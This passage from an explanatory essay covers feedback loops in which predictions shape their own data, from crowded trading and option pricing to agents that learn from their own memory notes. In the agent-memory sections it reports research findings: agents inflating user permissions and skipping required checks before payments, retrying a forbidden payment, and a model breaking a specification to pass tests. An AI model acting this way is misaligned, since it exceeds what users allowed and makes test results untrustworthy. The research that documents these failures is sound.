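$$\big(c\,(1 + 1.35\,\alpha) - 1\big)^2 + 0.25.$$

| Model | Error when nobody trades on it ($\alpha = 0$) | Error at full adoption ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast ($c = 1$) | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 1.35² + 0.25 = 2.07 |
| Cautious forecast ($c = 0.25$) | 0.75² + 0.25 = 0.81 | 0.41² + 0.25 = 0.42 |

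On past data, the full forecast is clearly better. But if the signal is 2 and everyone adopts the full forecast, traders buy so much that the average outcome is 2 − 1.35 × 2 = −0.7, and the price falls when the model predicted a rise. The cautious model forecasts 0.5 for the same signal. If everyone adopts it instead, traders buy less and the average outcome is about 1.3. The cautious model is better once adoption passes about 44%.

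The cautious model has a smaller error at full adoption because people who follow it trade less, not because it contains more information about the market. Each model is therefore scored on a different market, the one its own use creates. A developer who chose between them by backtest would pick the full forecast, which would be right for a firm that traded alone on a small scale. Schmitt invented the numbers to show that a reversal can happen.

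### Fading signals and the losses of August 2007

Signals tend to weaken after researchers publish them. In 2016, the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics of companies that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Portfolios based on these characteristics earned 26% less between the end of the original data and publication than they had during the period the studies covered, and 58% less after publication.

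Chance and selection can explain the drop before publication. The further drop afterwards is consistent with readers trading on the signals until the profits shrank, but it doesn't prove this, because trading also became cheaper over the decades and market conditions changed. Crowding can also be hard to recognise while it builds. As new investors adopt a strategy, their purchases raise the prices of shares that earlier followers already own, so the strategy's record can improve just before its returns decline.

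A sudden reversal is more dangerous than slow fading. Schmitt's main real-world example of crowding is the week of 6 August 2007. Many hedge funds that traded shares with statistical models lost heavily that week, although the US stock market ended it little changed. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later simulated a simple strategy of this type, which bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. It lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth.

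Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then had to sell as well. The quick recovery supports this explanation, because price changes caused by bad news about the companies would not normally have reversed within days. But hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so the evidence is indirect. Traders who usually stand ready to buy and sell may also have withdrawn, so any sale would have moved prices more. Worry about the growing credit crisis could also have led many funds to cut their risks at once.

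In either case, the funds' models could have been right about which shares were cheap. But the funds could tell little from past returns about how many other funds owned the same shares, or what would happen if they all sold at once.

### Random trades as a test

To measure $\beta$, a firm has to vary its trades independently of the signal. For example, it could toss a coin each time the signal appears and buy only on heads. On average, the news and the state of the market are the same for heads and tails, so the difference between the average outcomes, divided by the number of units bought, estimates $\beta$. Schmitt proves that such data can be used to estimate how a forecaster will perform when it trades, with a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Firms can get similar variation by randomizing the timing of small orders, or by introducing a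 model in some markets before others.

The test can require many trials. Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and a purchase raises the price by 0.1%. If $n$ trials are split evenly between buying and not buying, the standard error of the difference is 2 × 2%/√$n$. Reducing it to 0.05%, half the size of the effect, takes 6,400 trials. A firm that places thousands of orders a day could collect these quickly, but one that trades a few times a month could not.

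Schmitt's proof also assumes that the effect of a trade is proportional to its size and appears within a short time. Under the square-root pattern, an order four times as large has only twice the impact, so a firm that tested small orders and extrapolated in a straight line would overestimate the impact of large ones. A coin toss at one firm also can't show what will happen when competitors adopt the same signal. Schmitt suggests simulating markets with different levels of adoption and reporting how a model's performance changes, instead of giving a single score from past data.

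A small trader can often skip all this. Schmitt shows that the difference between a model's error in past data and its error in use has an upper limit:

$$|\text{difference}| \le L \times \text{average of } (\kappa \times \text{size of trade}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the most that one unit of trading can shift the outcome and $L$ is the most that the error measure can change per unit of outcome. Someone who buys 0.01% of a day's volume would move the price by about 0.001% if impact is proportional to size, or 0.01% under the square-root pattern. Both are tiny beside daily price changes of 2%, so past data are a reasonable guide. The amount of money matters here, and the complexity of the model does not. A very complex model can have almost no effect on the market, and a simple one can have a large effect if a big fund uses it.

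However, 1,000 such traders who follow the same signal would together buy 10% of a day's volume. Their combined impact would be about 1% if impact is proportional to size, or 0.3% under the square-root pattern. Each trader could be right that their own trades don't matter and still be wrong about how the forecast will perform.

### Retraining and stable points

Predictions that influence what they predict are called *performative*, a term that covers both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a mathematical framework for studying them. If $\theta$ stands for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise when people use that model, the loss its users actually experience is

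$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The settings appear twice, because they determine both the model's predictions and the data $z$ that its users judge those predictions against. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed and adjusts only the predictions. A *stable point* is a model that retraining would leave unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data its use produces.

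A model can be stable without being true or useful. The video platform's estimate of 8 minutes was stable, although the video's quality accounted for only 4 of those minutes. The retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients who had been denied treatment because of its advice.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) use a short formula in *Outside the Echo Chamber* to prove that a stable point can even be the worst available choice. One can read the formula as describing a bond dealer who must decide how many bonds, $\theta$, to keep in stock. Customers prefer dealers with plenty of stock, so their interest is $z = 0.75\,\theta$. The dealer's profit is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$.

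Each year the dealer treats last year's customer interest as fixed and chooses the stock that would maximise profit, which is $\theta = z$. Starting from 2 units, the dealer reduces the stock to 1.5, then 1.13, then 0.84, and so on towards zero. Each decision is the best response to the latest data, but the actual profit is $0.25\,\theta^2$, so it falls from 1 to 0.56, then 0.32, then 0.18. Zero is the stable point and also the least profitable choice, because a larger stock would have attracted enough customers to pay for itself.

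If customer interest responded more weakly, at only $0.4\,\theta$, the dealer would lose money on any stock, and retraining would correctly lead to zero. The dealer could not distinguish the two situations using records of customer interest at a single level of stock. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing a model with that response in mind. Estimating the response requires the same kind of deliberate variation as the random trades.

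Retraining may also never settle. In Schmitt's example at full adoption, the relationship between the signal and the outcome is $1 - 1.35c$, where $c$ is the model's current estimate of it. Retraining on the latest data would replace $c$ with that number. Starting from 1, $c$ becomes −0.35, then 1.47, then −0.99, so the model alternates between buying and selling on the same signal, with larger swings each time. A value of about 0.43 would match the outcomes it produces, but each retraining moves $c$ further from it.

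In July 2026, Hardt showed how a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. The penalty, a form of *regularisation*, adds $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the error that training minimises. This divides each newly learned value by $1+\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the sequence in Schmitt's example begins 1, −0.18, 0.62, 0.08, 0.44 and settles at 0.30.

That value has the right sign, so the model again predicts higher returns for shares with stronger signals, but it is neither the 0.43 that would match the outcomes nor the 1 that holds when nobody trades. Hardt proves that, with a large enough penalty, retraining always converges to the direction of the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. This holds for any strength of feedback, as long as a stable signal exists. The predictions end up with the right sizes relative to each other, but not the right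 absolute sizes. On a video platform where 90% of clicks came from a video's position and 10% from its quality, the model would still end up ranking videos by quality.

The result is encouraging for someone who only needs a ranking, but the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose two shares have the same stable signal of 1%, with a feedback strength of 0.2 for a heavily traded share and 0.8 for a thinly traded one. By Hardt's formula with $\delta = 1$, the predictions settle at 1/(2 − 0.2), or 0.56%, for the heavily traded share and 1/(2 − 0.8), or 0.83%, for the thinly traded one. The model ranks the thinly traded share higher only because its own purchases move that price more, which is the same mistake investors in self-inflated funds make.

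### An option formula that changed its market

The best-known historical example of a financial model that may have made itself more accurate is a formula for pricing options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, $K$. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of an option that its owner can use only after a time $T$:

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

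$S$ is the current share price, $r$ the interest rate, and $N$ the cumulative normal distribution. A trader can look up every quantity except $\sigma$, the share's volatility. For a $100 share and a three-month option to buy it at $100, with an interest rate of zero, the formula gives $3.99 if the volatility is 20% a year and $5.98 if it is 30%.

The formula assumes that volatility is constant, that prices never jump and that trading costs nothing. A simple test is to take the market prices of several options on the same share and calculate the volatility that each price implies. If the formula is right, options with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their value of $K$.

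The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo traced the formula's history in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), partly through interviews with participants. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, market prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Black began selling sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor. They bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards the calculated values. By the late 1970s, the formula fitted market prices closely.

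The fit may also have improved for reasons other than the formula's use. Trading became cheaper, and borrowing money and shares became easier, so the market came closer to the formula's assumptions. MacKenzie and Millo regard these changes as part of the explanation. The formula may also have been a good estimate of what options were worth, and traders might have moved towards similar prices without it, though there is no way to repeat the 1970s without the formula and check.

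On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. Since then, options that protect against a large market fall have cost more than the formula implies if the same volatility is used for all options. Traders still use the formula but enter different volatilities for different values of $K$, which contradicts one of its assumptions.

MacKenzie and Millo connect the crash to *portfolio insurance*, a strategy based on the same theory as the formula. Funds that used it aimed to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. If these sales made the crash worse, the use of option theory helped cause the kind of sudden fall that the formula rules out. How much it contributed is disputed, because share prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance. Whatever its cause, the crash may also have changed option prices by reminding traders that such falls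 are possible.

A held-out test on option prices from the early 1980s would have supported the formula, because traders were using it to set those prices and the data contained no crash like the one in 1987.

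## Language models that learn from their own text and notes

In the feedback loops involving police patrols, house prices and share prices, a model's output affected its later data by changing what people did. A language model can write the data directly. Developers may train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or an agent may save its conclusions and later read them as evidence. Officers sent to the wrong district add to the crime records only if they find a crime there, but an agent's mistaken note becomes part of its records as soon as the agent writes it.

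### Training on model-written text

A calculation with the normal distribution shows how training on generated data can reduce variety. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 numbers from that fit, and keeps going. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Any sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average the estimate is only 99/100 of the correct value. After 100 rounds, the expected share of the original variance that remains is

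$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. The mean also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. A held-out test would not detect either change if it used new numbers drawn from the previous fit, because each fit is close to the one before it.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in generative models trained on their predecessors' output and called it *model collapse*. Rare content tends to disappear first, because generated text contains less of it than the original data did. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the old training data in every round. Other researchers soon replied that developers usually keep their original data and add to it, which prevents the collapse.

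The normal distribution shows why this works. If each fit uses all the numbers drawn so far, including the original 100, the new numbers make up half of the data in the second round, a third in the third round, and so on. Their contributions to the squared error of the mean shrink with the squares of those shares, so the total can never exceed

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

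times the squared error of the first fit. The expected variance stays above 98% of the original, however many rounds follow. According to Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, later work found the same limit of π²/6 for a much wider range of models.

Vu and her co-authors ask what happens when several companies train on internet text that all of their models helped to write. In their framework, each company starts with shared public data and some private data, then updates its model on a mixture of the original data and everyone's output. They find that this can help a company whose data contain too little information about some quantity. Its model starts with a biased estimate, and output from models trained on more informative data can remove the bias. But the models also become more alike, so agreement between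 two models trained on each other's output is weaker evidence than agreement between two that were developed separately.

### Lessons that preserve a mistake

An agent's output can feed back into its input without any retraining. Many agents save notes about their work in an external *memory* and retrieve them for later tasks, which changes the text the model works from but not the model itself.

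Suppose an airline's rules forbid customers to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay with one, and the booking system rejects it. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and saves a lesson to rearrange them and try the forbidden payment again. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this a *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes an error, endorses it when looking back, and stores it as guidance. The term does not cover a note that accurately records the failure, or an error that first appears while the agent is writing the lesson.

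Their remedy is to have one model judge the work of others. Two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and drafts up to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and a lesson enters the memory only if both approve.

Human annotators checked lessons from a set of retail tasks for traps, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. Traps made up 22% of the lessons an agent saved after reflecting on a single attempt, 16% and 11% of those from two versions of a published method called ReasoningBank, and 5% of those from the new method. The annotators examined only tasks with at least one failed attempt. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons the annotators rated, so the margin of error is unknown.

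The review step removed most wrong lessons but also some correct ones. Of every 100 draft lessons, 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. The two reviewers together let through about 66 of the correct ones and only 2 or 3 of the wrong ones. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve the same wrong lesson about 13% of the time (0.40 × 0.32). The actual figure was 12%, so their mistakes were close to independent on these tasks. Reviewers that shared a misconception would catch fewer wrong lessons. These reviewers also only read the records of the four attempts, and nobody tested the lessons before storing them.

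Zhu and colleagues tested whether bad lessons affect behaviour by choosing new tasks for which the agent would retrieve a known bad lesson, then running it 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with the lesson corrected. So the model was prone to the error even without the lesson, which may be why it originally endorsed the error.

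On new tasks from three customer-service domains, the agent succeeded 76.4% of the time with no memory and 76.5% of the time with lessons from simple self-reflection, which only the agent itself had checked. With the reviewed lessons, it succeeded 85.1% of the time.

Models often follow retrieved advice even when it is wrong. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but incorrect advice about tasks on websites. In 63% to 72% of cases, the model's first action followed the advice. More capable models complied about as often as weaker ones, but their success rates could fall further. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 49% on the same tasks without the advice. The smallest Gemma model succeeded 21% of the time when it followed the advice and 23% without it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and chose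 tasks on which memory was likely to matter, so these rates do not show how often agents mislead themselves in ordinary use.

### A store of the agent's own answers

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studied what happens when an agent keeps reading and adding to its own notes for a long time, using a very simple memory. The researchers invented a company, so that the agent would have no prior knowledge of it, and gave it a financial figure, such as 68.91 million. They then made a false version of the figure by changing one digit. The memory started with ten records, nine of them false in the main experiment, and was *append-only*, meaning that nothing was ever deleted or overwritten. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight randomly chosen records, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the memory.

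Five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters completed 220 runs. In 173 runs, more than half of the final records were false, and in 39, at most 31% were false. The other 8 runs ended in between. The final share of false records averaged 79%, but only 8% of the runs finished within ten percentage points of that average.

The middle is nearly empty because how often the models repeat the false figure depends on how many of the retrieved records are false. When all eight retrieved records were false, Google's Gemma 3 27B always gave a false answer. It did so 93% of the time with seven false records, 10% with six, and at most 5% with five or fewer. These rates can be used to calculate how likely the next answer is to be true at different points in a run.

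| Point in the run | True records in the memory | Chance that the next answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 of 10 | 6% |
| After one true answer | 2 of 11 | 49% |
| After two true answers | 3 of 12 | 72% |
| After three true answers | 4 of 13 | 83% |
| After ten false answers | 1 of 20 | 3% |
| After ten false answers, then a true one | 2 of 21 | 15% |

An early true answer makes the next one much more likely, and after a few in a row the run starts to recover. After ten false answers, a single true one has far less effect, because the agent will probably not retrieve both true records together.

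The initial difference between runs can be small. In two Gemma runs, the agent first retrieved seven false records and one true one. In one run, its first answer was the true figure, which it gave 148 times out of 150 over the whole run. In the other, its first answer was the false figure, and it never gave the true one.

If the agent retrieved one record and always repeated it, the memory would behave like the policing urn, and the share of false records could settle anywhere. Showing the agent eight records at once pushes the share towards the extremes. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this effect depends on how the model responds to the records. When they replaced the model with a program that gave the false figure 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved, more than a third of the runs ended with a share in the middle.

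A simulation based on Gemma's copying rates predicted that 61% of its runs would end with mostly false records, close to the actual 68%. But those rates are averages over many invented companies, and the choice of company and figure explained far more of the variation in results than the choice of model (58% against 6%). The rates may also be biased by selection. An agent that starts with mostly false records will retrieve mostly true ones only if the run is already recovering, so the low copying rates may describe companies on which Gemma recovers easily. This could help explain the surprising result that half of Gemma's 20 runs still ended with mostly false records when only one of the ten original records was false.

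Chen and colleagues expected more capable models to do better, and predicted that fewer than half of those models' runs would end mostly false. In fact, all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o did, or 85% overall. Neither model was among the most capable by September 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Models are less likely to repeat a false record when they already know the answer well. In another experiment, the records gave the capitals of 36 real places, and the false ones named the capital of another place. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. With nine of ten original records false, about 17% of the runs in this experiment ended mostly false. A memory full of details about one client or project is probably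 closer to the invented company, because a model can't have learned such details in training.

An append-only memory never loses the true record, so even in the worst possible run, one of the 160 final records is true. In a separate test with memories that were 90% false, four models gave the true figure in about 18% of single attempts, but with eight attempts they gave it at least once for 69% of the questions. A low score on a single attempt therefore does not mean that the information is gone. However, nothing in the eight answers shows a user which one is true.

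### Consistency checks, source labels and early corrections

Chen and colleagues tested a strict check that saved an agent's answer to memory only if it matched the majority of the retrieved records. With all five models, the check helped or did no harm when the memory started mostly true, but made things worse when it started mostly false. If seven of the eight retrieved records are false and the agent gives the true figure, the check rejects the correct answer. Three models whose memories ended 73%, 75% and 93% false without the check all ended above 99% false with it.

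Agreement is good evidence when records come from separate observations, but most records in this memory are the agent's answers to earlier copies of the same records. Chen and colleagues caution that their check is the simplest possible one. Some published systems also consider how recent a record is or what kind of information it contains, and those systems may behave differently.

Correct information from outside can help a run recover from false records, and it helps most when it comes early. In one experiment, researchers added 15 correct records over 150 steps. When the correct records came at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% when none were added. These percentages come from only 15 runs each. A larger experiment, with 45 correct records and 220 runs for each schedule, gave the same order.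 The average final share of false records was about 46% with early records, 52% with evenly spread records and 60% with late ones.

Early corrections matter more because the memory is still small. Adding 15 correct records to the original ten reduces the false share from 90% to 36% (9/25), so the agent will usually see more true records than false ones from then on. If the agent has already given 135 false answers, the same 15 records only reduce the false share from 144/145 to 144/160, or 90%. In the smaller experiment, 20% of runs ended mostly false when 5 correct records were added at the start, compared with 47% when 45 were added at the end. For someone who can check only a limited number of facts, this is a reason to check an agent's first notes on a subject most carefully.

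Another possible safeguard is to label each record with its source, so that the agent can discount its own earlier answers. When most of the records in memory were false, labels reduced the share of false records for only two of the five models. One model's rate of repeating false figures fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Labeling the agent's own notes helps only if they are less reliable than the other records. Here the notes were about as accurate as the records they were based on, so the label did little to show which figure was true.

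Even labels that carried no information affected the memories. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels, the memories ended up closer to those with misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and truthful ones. In tests with partly accurate labels, none of the five models benefited steadily more as accuracy rose, so the researchers withdrew their initial idea that this would happen.

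The most important limit on these experiments is that records were chosen at random. Many real systems instead search for the records whose meaning most closely matches the question. When Chen and colleagues switched to such a search, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for memories that started 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% for those that started 90% false. The question does not contain the figure, so the search has almost no basis for ranking true records above false ones. It tends to return the same records at every step, so those records keep their influence whether they are true or false.

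The results also depend on the rule that nothing is ever deleted. A memory that overwrites old entries could recover in ways this one can't, or could lose the truth altogether. Chen and colleagues cannot explain why a run's outcome is often clear after two or three steps, and do not claim to know how often deployed agents fall into this pattern.

### A market agent that counts its own forecasts

Repeated notes can produce false confidence even if the original evidence is sound. In a hypothetical example, a market agent starts the week assigning equal probabilities to a share rising or falling over the next month. On Monday it reads an analyst's report of a kind that appears twice as often before a rise as before a fall. The odds of a rise become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and the agent saves a note that the share will probably rise.

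On Tuesday it finds the note and treats it as a new piece of evidence, as strong as the report. The odds double to 4 to 1, and the agent saves another forecast. If it does the same every day, the odds after $k$ days are

$$2^k : 1.$$

By Friday the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. The agent now has five notes that agree, but the only evidence about the share is still Monday's report, so the correct probability is still 67%.

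Statisticians have a formula for how much information related observations contain. If $n$ observations have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0, five notes count as five, and if $\rho$ is 1, as with the market agent's copies, they count as one. Chen and colleagues had to make this correction to their own results. In one experiment they ran five models on each of nine invented companies, and runs about the same company tended to end in the same way. With a correlation of 0.69, the 45 runs contained about as much information as 12 independent ones.

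In the hypothetical case, every new forecast would pass a consistency check. Recording that each note derives from Monday's report would let the agent count the report only once, though the experiments with labels suggest that a model might not use that information correctly. The most reliable test is to compare many such forecasts with later prices. This would show, for example, if the agent is usually 97% confident on this kind of evidence but right only 67% of the time. The results would be harder to interpret if the agent traded heavily enough to move the price. The test also requires later prices, so the agent could not use it on Friday to learn that the report had been a poor guide, for instance because the analyst had found a pattern in random price movements.

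### Deleted rules and misplaced notes

Deleting a bad lesson may not end its influence. If someone removes the lesson about travel certificates, the agent's records still include the attempts it made while following it. An agent that later searches those records for useful habits could learn the same lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

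Their design, published in October 2026, keeps records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but no general rules. For each new task, the agent can draw up guidance from similar past attempts, which it then discards. Wang and colleagues compared this design with other kinds of memory on new tasks, using three benchmarks and three models. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of benchmark and model.

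| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| General rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and general rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Agents did better with stored rules than with no memory, but on average they did worse with both records and rules than with records alone. This fits the idea that stored rules preserve mistakes but doesn't prove it, because rules can also take up space or distract the model. Wang and colleagues found that later rules resembled earlier ones, an association they describe as consistent with error reproduction. Their own design does not fully prevent errors from carrying over, because temporary guidance affects what the agent does, and the agent keeps a record of what it did.

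An agent can also go wrong by applying accurate records where they no longer hold. In November 2026, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues described in *The Memory Trap* how agents carried a habit learned in a harmless task into a dangerous one. In their experiments, during a minor coding chore such as deleting an old to-do file, a user tells an agent that it doesn't need to keep asking for confirmation. In a later session, the agent faces a simulated high-stakes task, such as making a large payment, where it should check something first.

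Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases when they had no memory of the chore. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Much of the error arose when the agents wrote the notes. In 93% of the 599 notes that the researchers rated, the agents recorded broader permission than the user had given. One note was worded as a general rule that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions.

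Some agents therefore followed a note that was already false. To test separately how agents use an accurate memory, Liang and colleagues also gave them the full transcript of the original conversation. The transcript showed exactly what the user had said and about which task, yet the two models still acted without the check in 10% to 60% of cases. They applied the user's real permission to situations it had never covered. FutureSearch's forecasting agent made the same kind of mistake when it expected the EU's run of sanctions amendments to continue after the reason for them had passed.

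A similar effect appeared in programming. The agents first repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct. In a later benchmark, passing the tests required breaking the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 broke it to pass in 29% of cases without memory and in 74% with its notes from the earlier repairs. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, was barely affected.

The researchers deliberately chose later tasks that the original permission or habit did not fit, and they loaded the memory every time, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. How broad a note looked to the raters did not reliably predict how often the agent would act unsafely, so anyone auditing an agent's memory would have to test what the agent does with a note in a new situation, as well as read the note.

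## Whether the world settles which patterns are real

A memory full of an agent's own false answers contains a strong pattern, and so does a set of chest X-rays with a metal token in the corner. The diagnosis that these patterns are not real, and that a better system would learn only the real ones, assumes that real patterns differ from the rest. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1980s about whether that difference exists in the world or whether people draw it to suit their purposes.

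### Data and phenomena

To find the melting point of lead, a chemist melts samples many times and reads a thermometer each time. The readings differ slightly because they also depend on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and when the observer notices the melting. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, call the readings *data*. The melting point itself, about 327°C, is a *phenomenon*, a stable feature of the world for which data are evidence. A theory of how lead atoms bind can explain why lead melts near 327°C, but no theory will explain why one particular reading was 326.8°C.

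Bogen and Woodward hold that phenomena belong to the world and not just to the way people describe it. One sign is that very different methods can detect the same phenomenon. In 1973, physicists at two laboratories found evidence of weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles. The team at CERN took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which roughly 100 seemed to show the effect. The other team used electronic detectors and, in a crucial run, counted 8 of about 330 records as evidence. If an effect appears in only one specialised kind of data, or changes with the details of the method, Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artefact.

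### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett came to the question from the philosophy of mind. People predict each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs, and he asked in what sense beliefs exist if nobody can find them as separate objects in the brain. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he suggested that beliefs are patterns and gave a test for when a pattern is real.

Dennett's main example is a picture made of 900 dots, which form five black bars with some dots in the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits, so the whole description takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone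 has found that description.

Real patterns also support prediction. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide which of them has the real pattern, because the choice between a simpler rule and a more accurate one depends on how much harm errors do and how much work the calculations take.

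In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross kept the requirements of prediction and economy and added, roughly, that a pattern is real only if no more economical pattern makes the same predictions. They wanted to keep too many patterns from counting as real, and to make a pattern's reality independent of how much noise an observer will tolerate.

### McAllister's objection

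The philosopher James McAllister thinks no such test can work. He first argued this against Bogen and Woodward in 1997 and extended the argument to Dennett, Ladyman and Ross in 2026.

He starts from a piece of arithmetic. Anyone can write a dataset $E$ as the sum of a pattern $A$ and a remainder $R_A$:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x).$$

The remainder is what is left after subtracting the pattern from the data, so every pattern of the right length will fit. The table shows three ways to divide the data 3, 5, 4, 6 into a pattern and a remainder.

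| Pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | −1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0 | −7, 5, −6, 6 |

Scientists often use several of these divisions at once, so that one study treats as noise what another sets out to explain. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives the example of the height of the sea around the world. The largest pattern is a flattened sphere, with the sea surface about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. A second pattern consists of broad hills and valleys, which form because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth and makes gravity vary. The sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka for this reason. Smaller patterns include a difference of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which oceanographers explain by currents, winds,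 water density and other local causes.

People know about structures in the world only through patterns in data, so a claimed difference between structures has to appear as a difference between patterns. McAllister gives an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the current in a wire differently depending on whether the wire or the magnet was moving through the ether, a substance they believed filled space. Einstein pointed out in 1905 that the measurements were the same in both cases, and concluded that there was only one phenomenon.

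Anyone who says that only some patterns correspond to structures in the world must name a detectable difference between those patterns and the others. McAllister adds two conditions. People must be able to detect the difference without already knowing which structures exist, since the patterns are supposed to reveal that. The difference also cannot depend on a human choice, such as a rule that noise must stay below 10%.

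McAllister then argues that the proposed tests fail. Prediction is supposed to show that a pattern carries over to new data. But the new data also contain every pattern at some level of noise, so a failed prediction only shows that the noise is higher than people thought. How economically a pattern describes the data depends on what else affects them. The tide in a harbour may give the shortest description of the water level on a calm day, while another curve may do better in a storm, although the tide is still there. Ladyman and Ross's test relies on current physics to determine which predictions are possible. According to McAllister, it also allows only one real pattern in each dataset, and they give no reason for this limit.

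If nothing separates the patterns, they all have the same claim to be real. McAllister also argues for this directly, on the grounds that the world produced the whole dataset, so something in the world must have produced each part of it. Even noise can be informative. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their records, but Elizabeth Griffin later used them to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

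In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), McAllister held that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena. On that view, Kepler could take the orbit of Mars to be an ellipse with a certain amount of noise, and Newton could take it to be a more complicated curve with less noise. In 2026 McAllister still says that investigators choose which patterns to study, but he no longer says that their choice settles which ones correspond to something in the world. Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter of the book in which this new version appeared but died before he could, as the co-editor Tyler Millhouse recounts in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

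### Where the argument is weak

McAllister's direct argument is the least convincing part of his case. If the sea at some spot is 5 metres above a reference level, its height is also 1,005 metres minus 1,000 metres, but this does not require anything to have raised the sea by 1,005 metres or lowered it by 1,000. The world produced the 5 metres, and it does not follow that each term in the subtraction has its own cause. McAllister could reply that once someone chooses to subtract 1,000, the causes of the 5 metres also determine the 1,005. But then calling the 1,005 evidence of a structure adds no information beyond the 5 metres.

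In his case against prediction, McAllister overlooks chance, a threshold that nobody has to choose. Dennett asked only that a pattern do better than chance. If 100 people forecast a share's direction by coin toss for 100 days, the best of them will probably be right on about 62 days. Afterwards, like the best of the worthless trading strategies, that person will do no better than chance. McAllister would describe this as a rise in the noise from 38% to 50%. But when two outcomes are equally likely, a forecast that is wrong 50% of the time contains no information.

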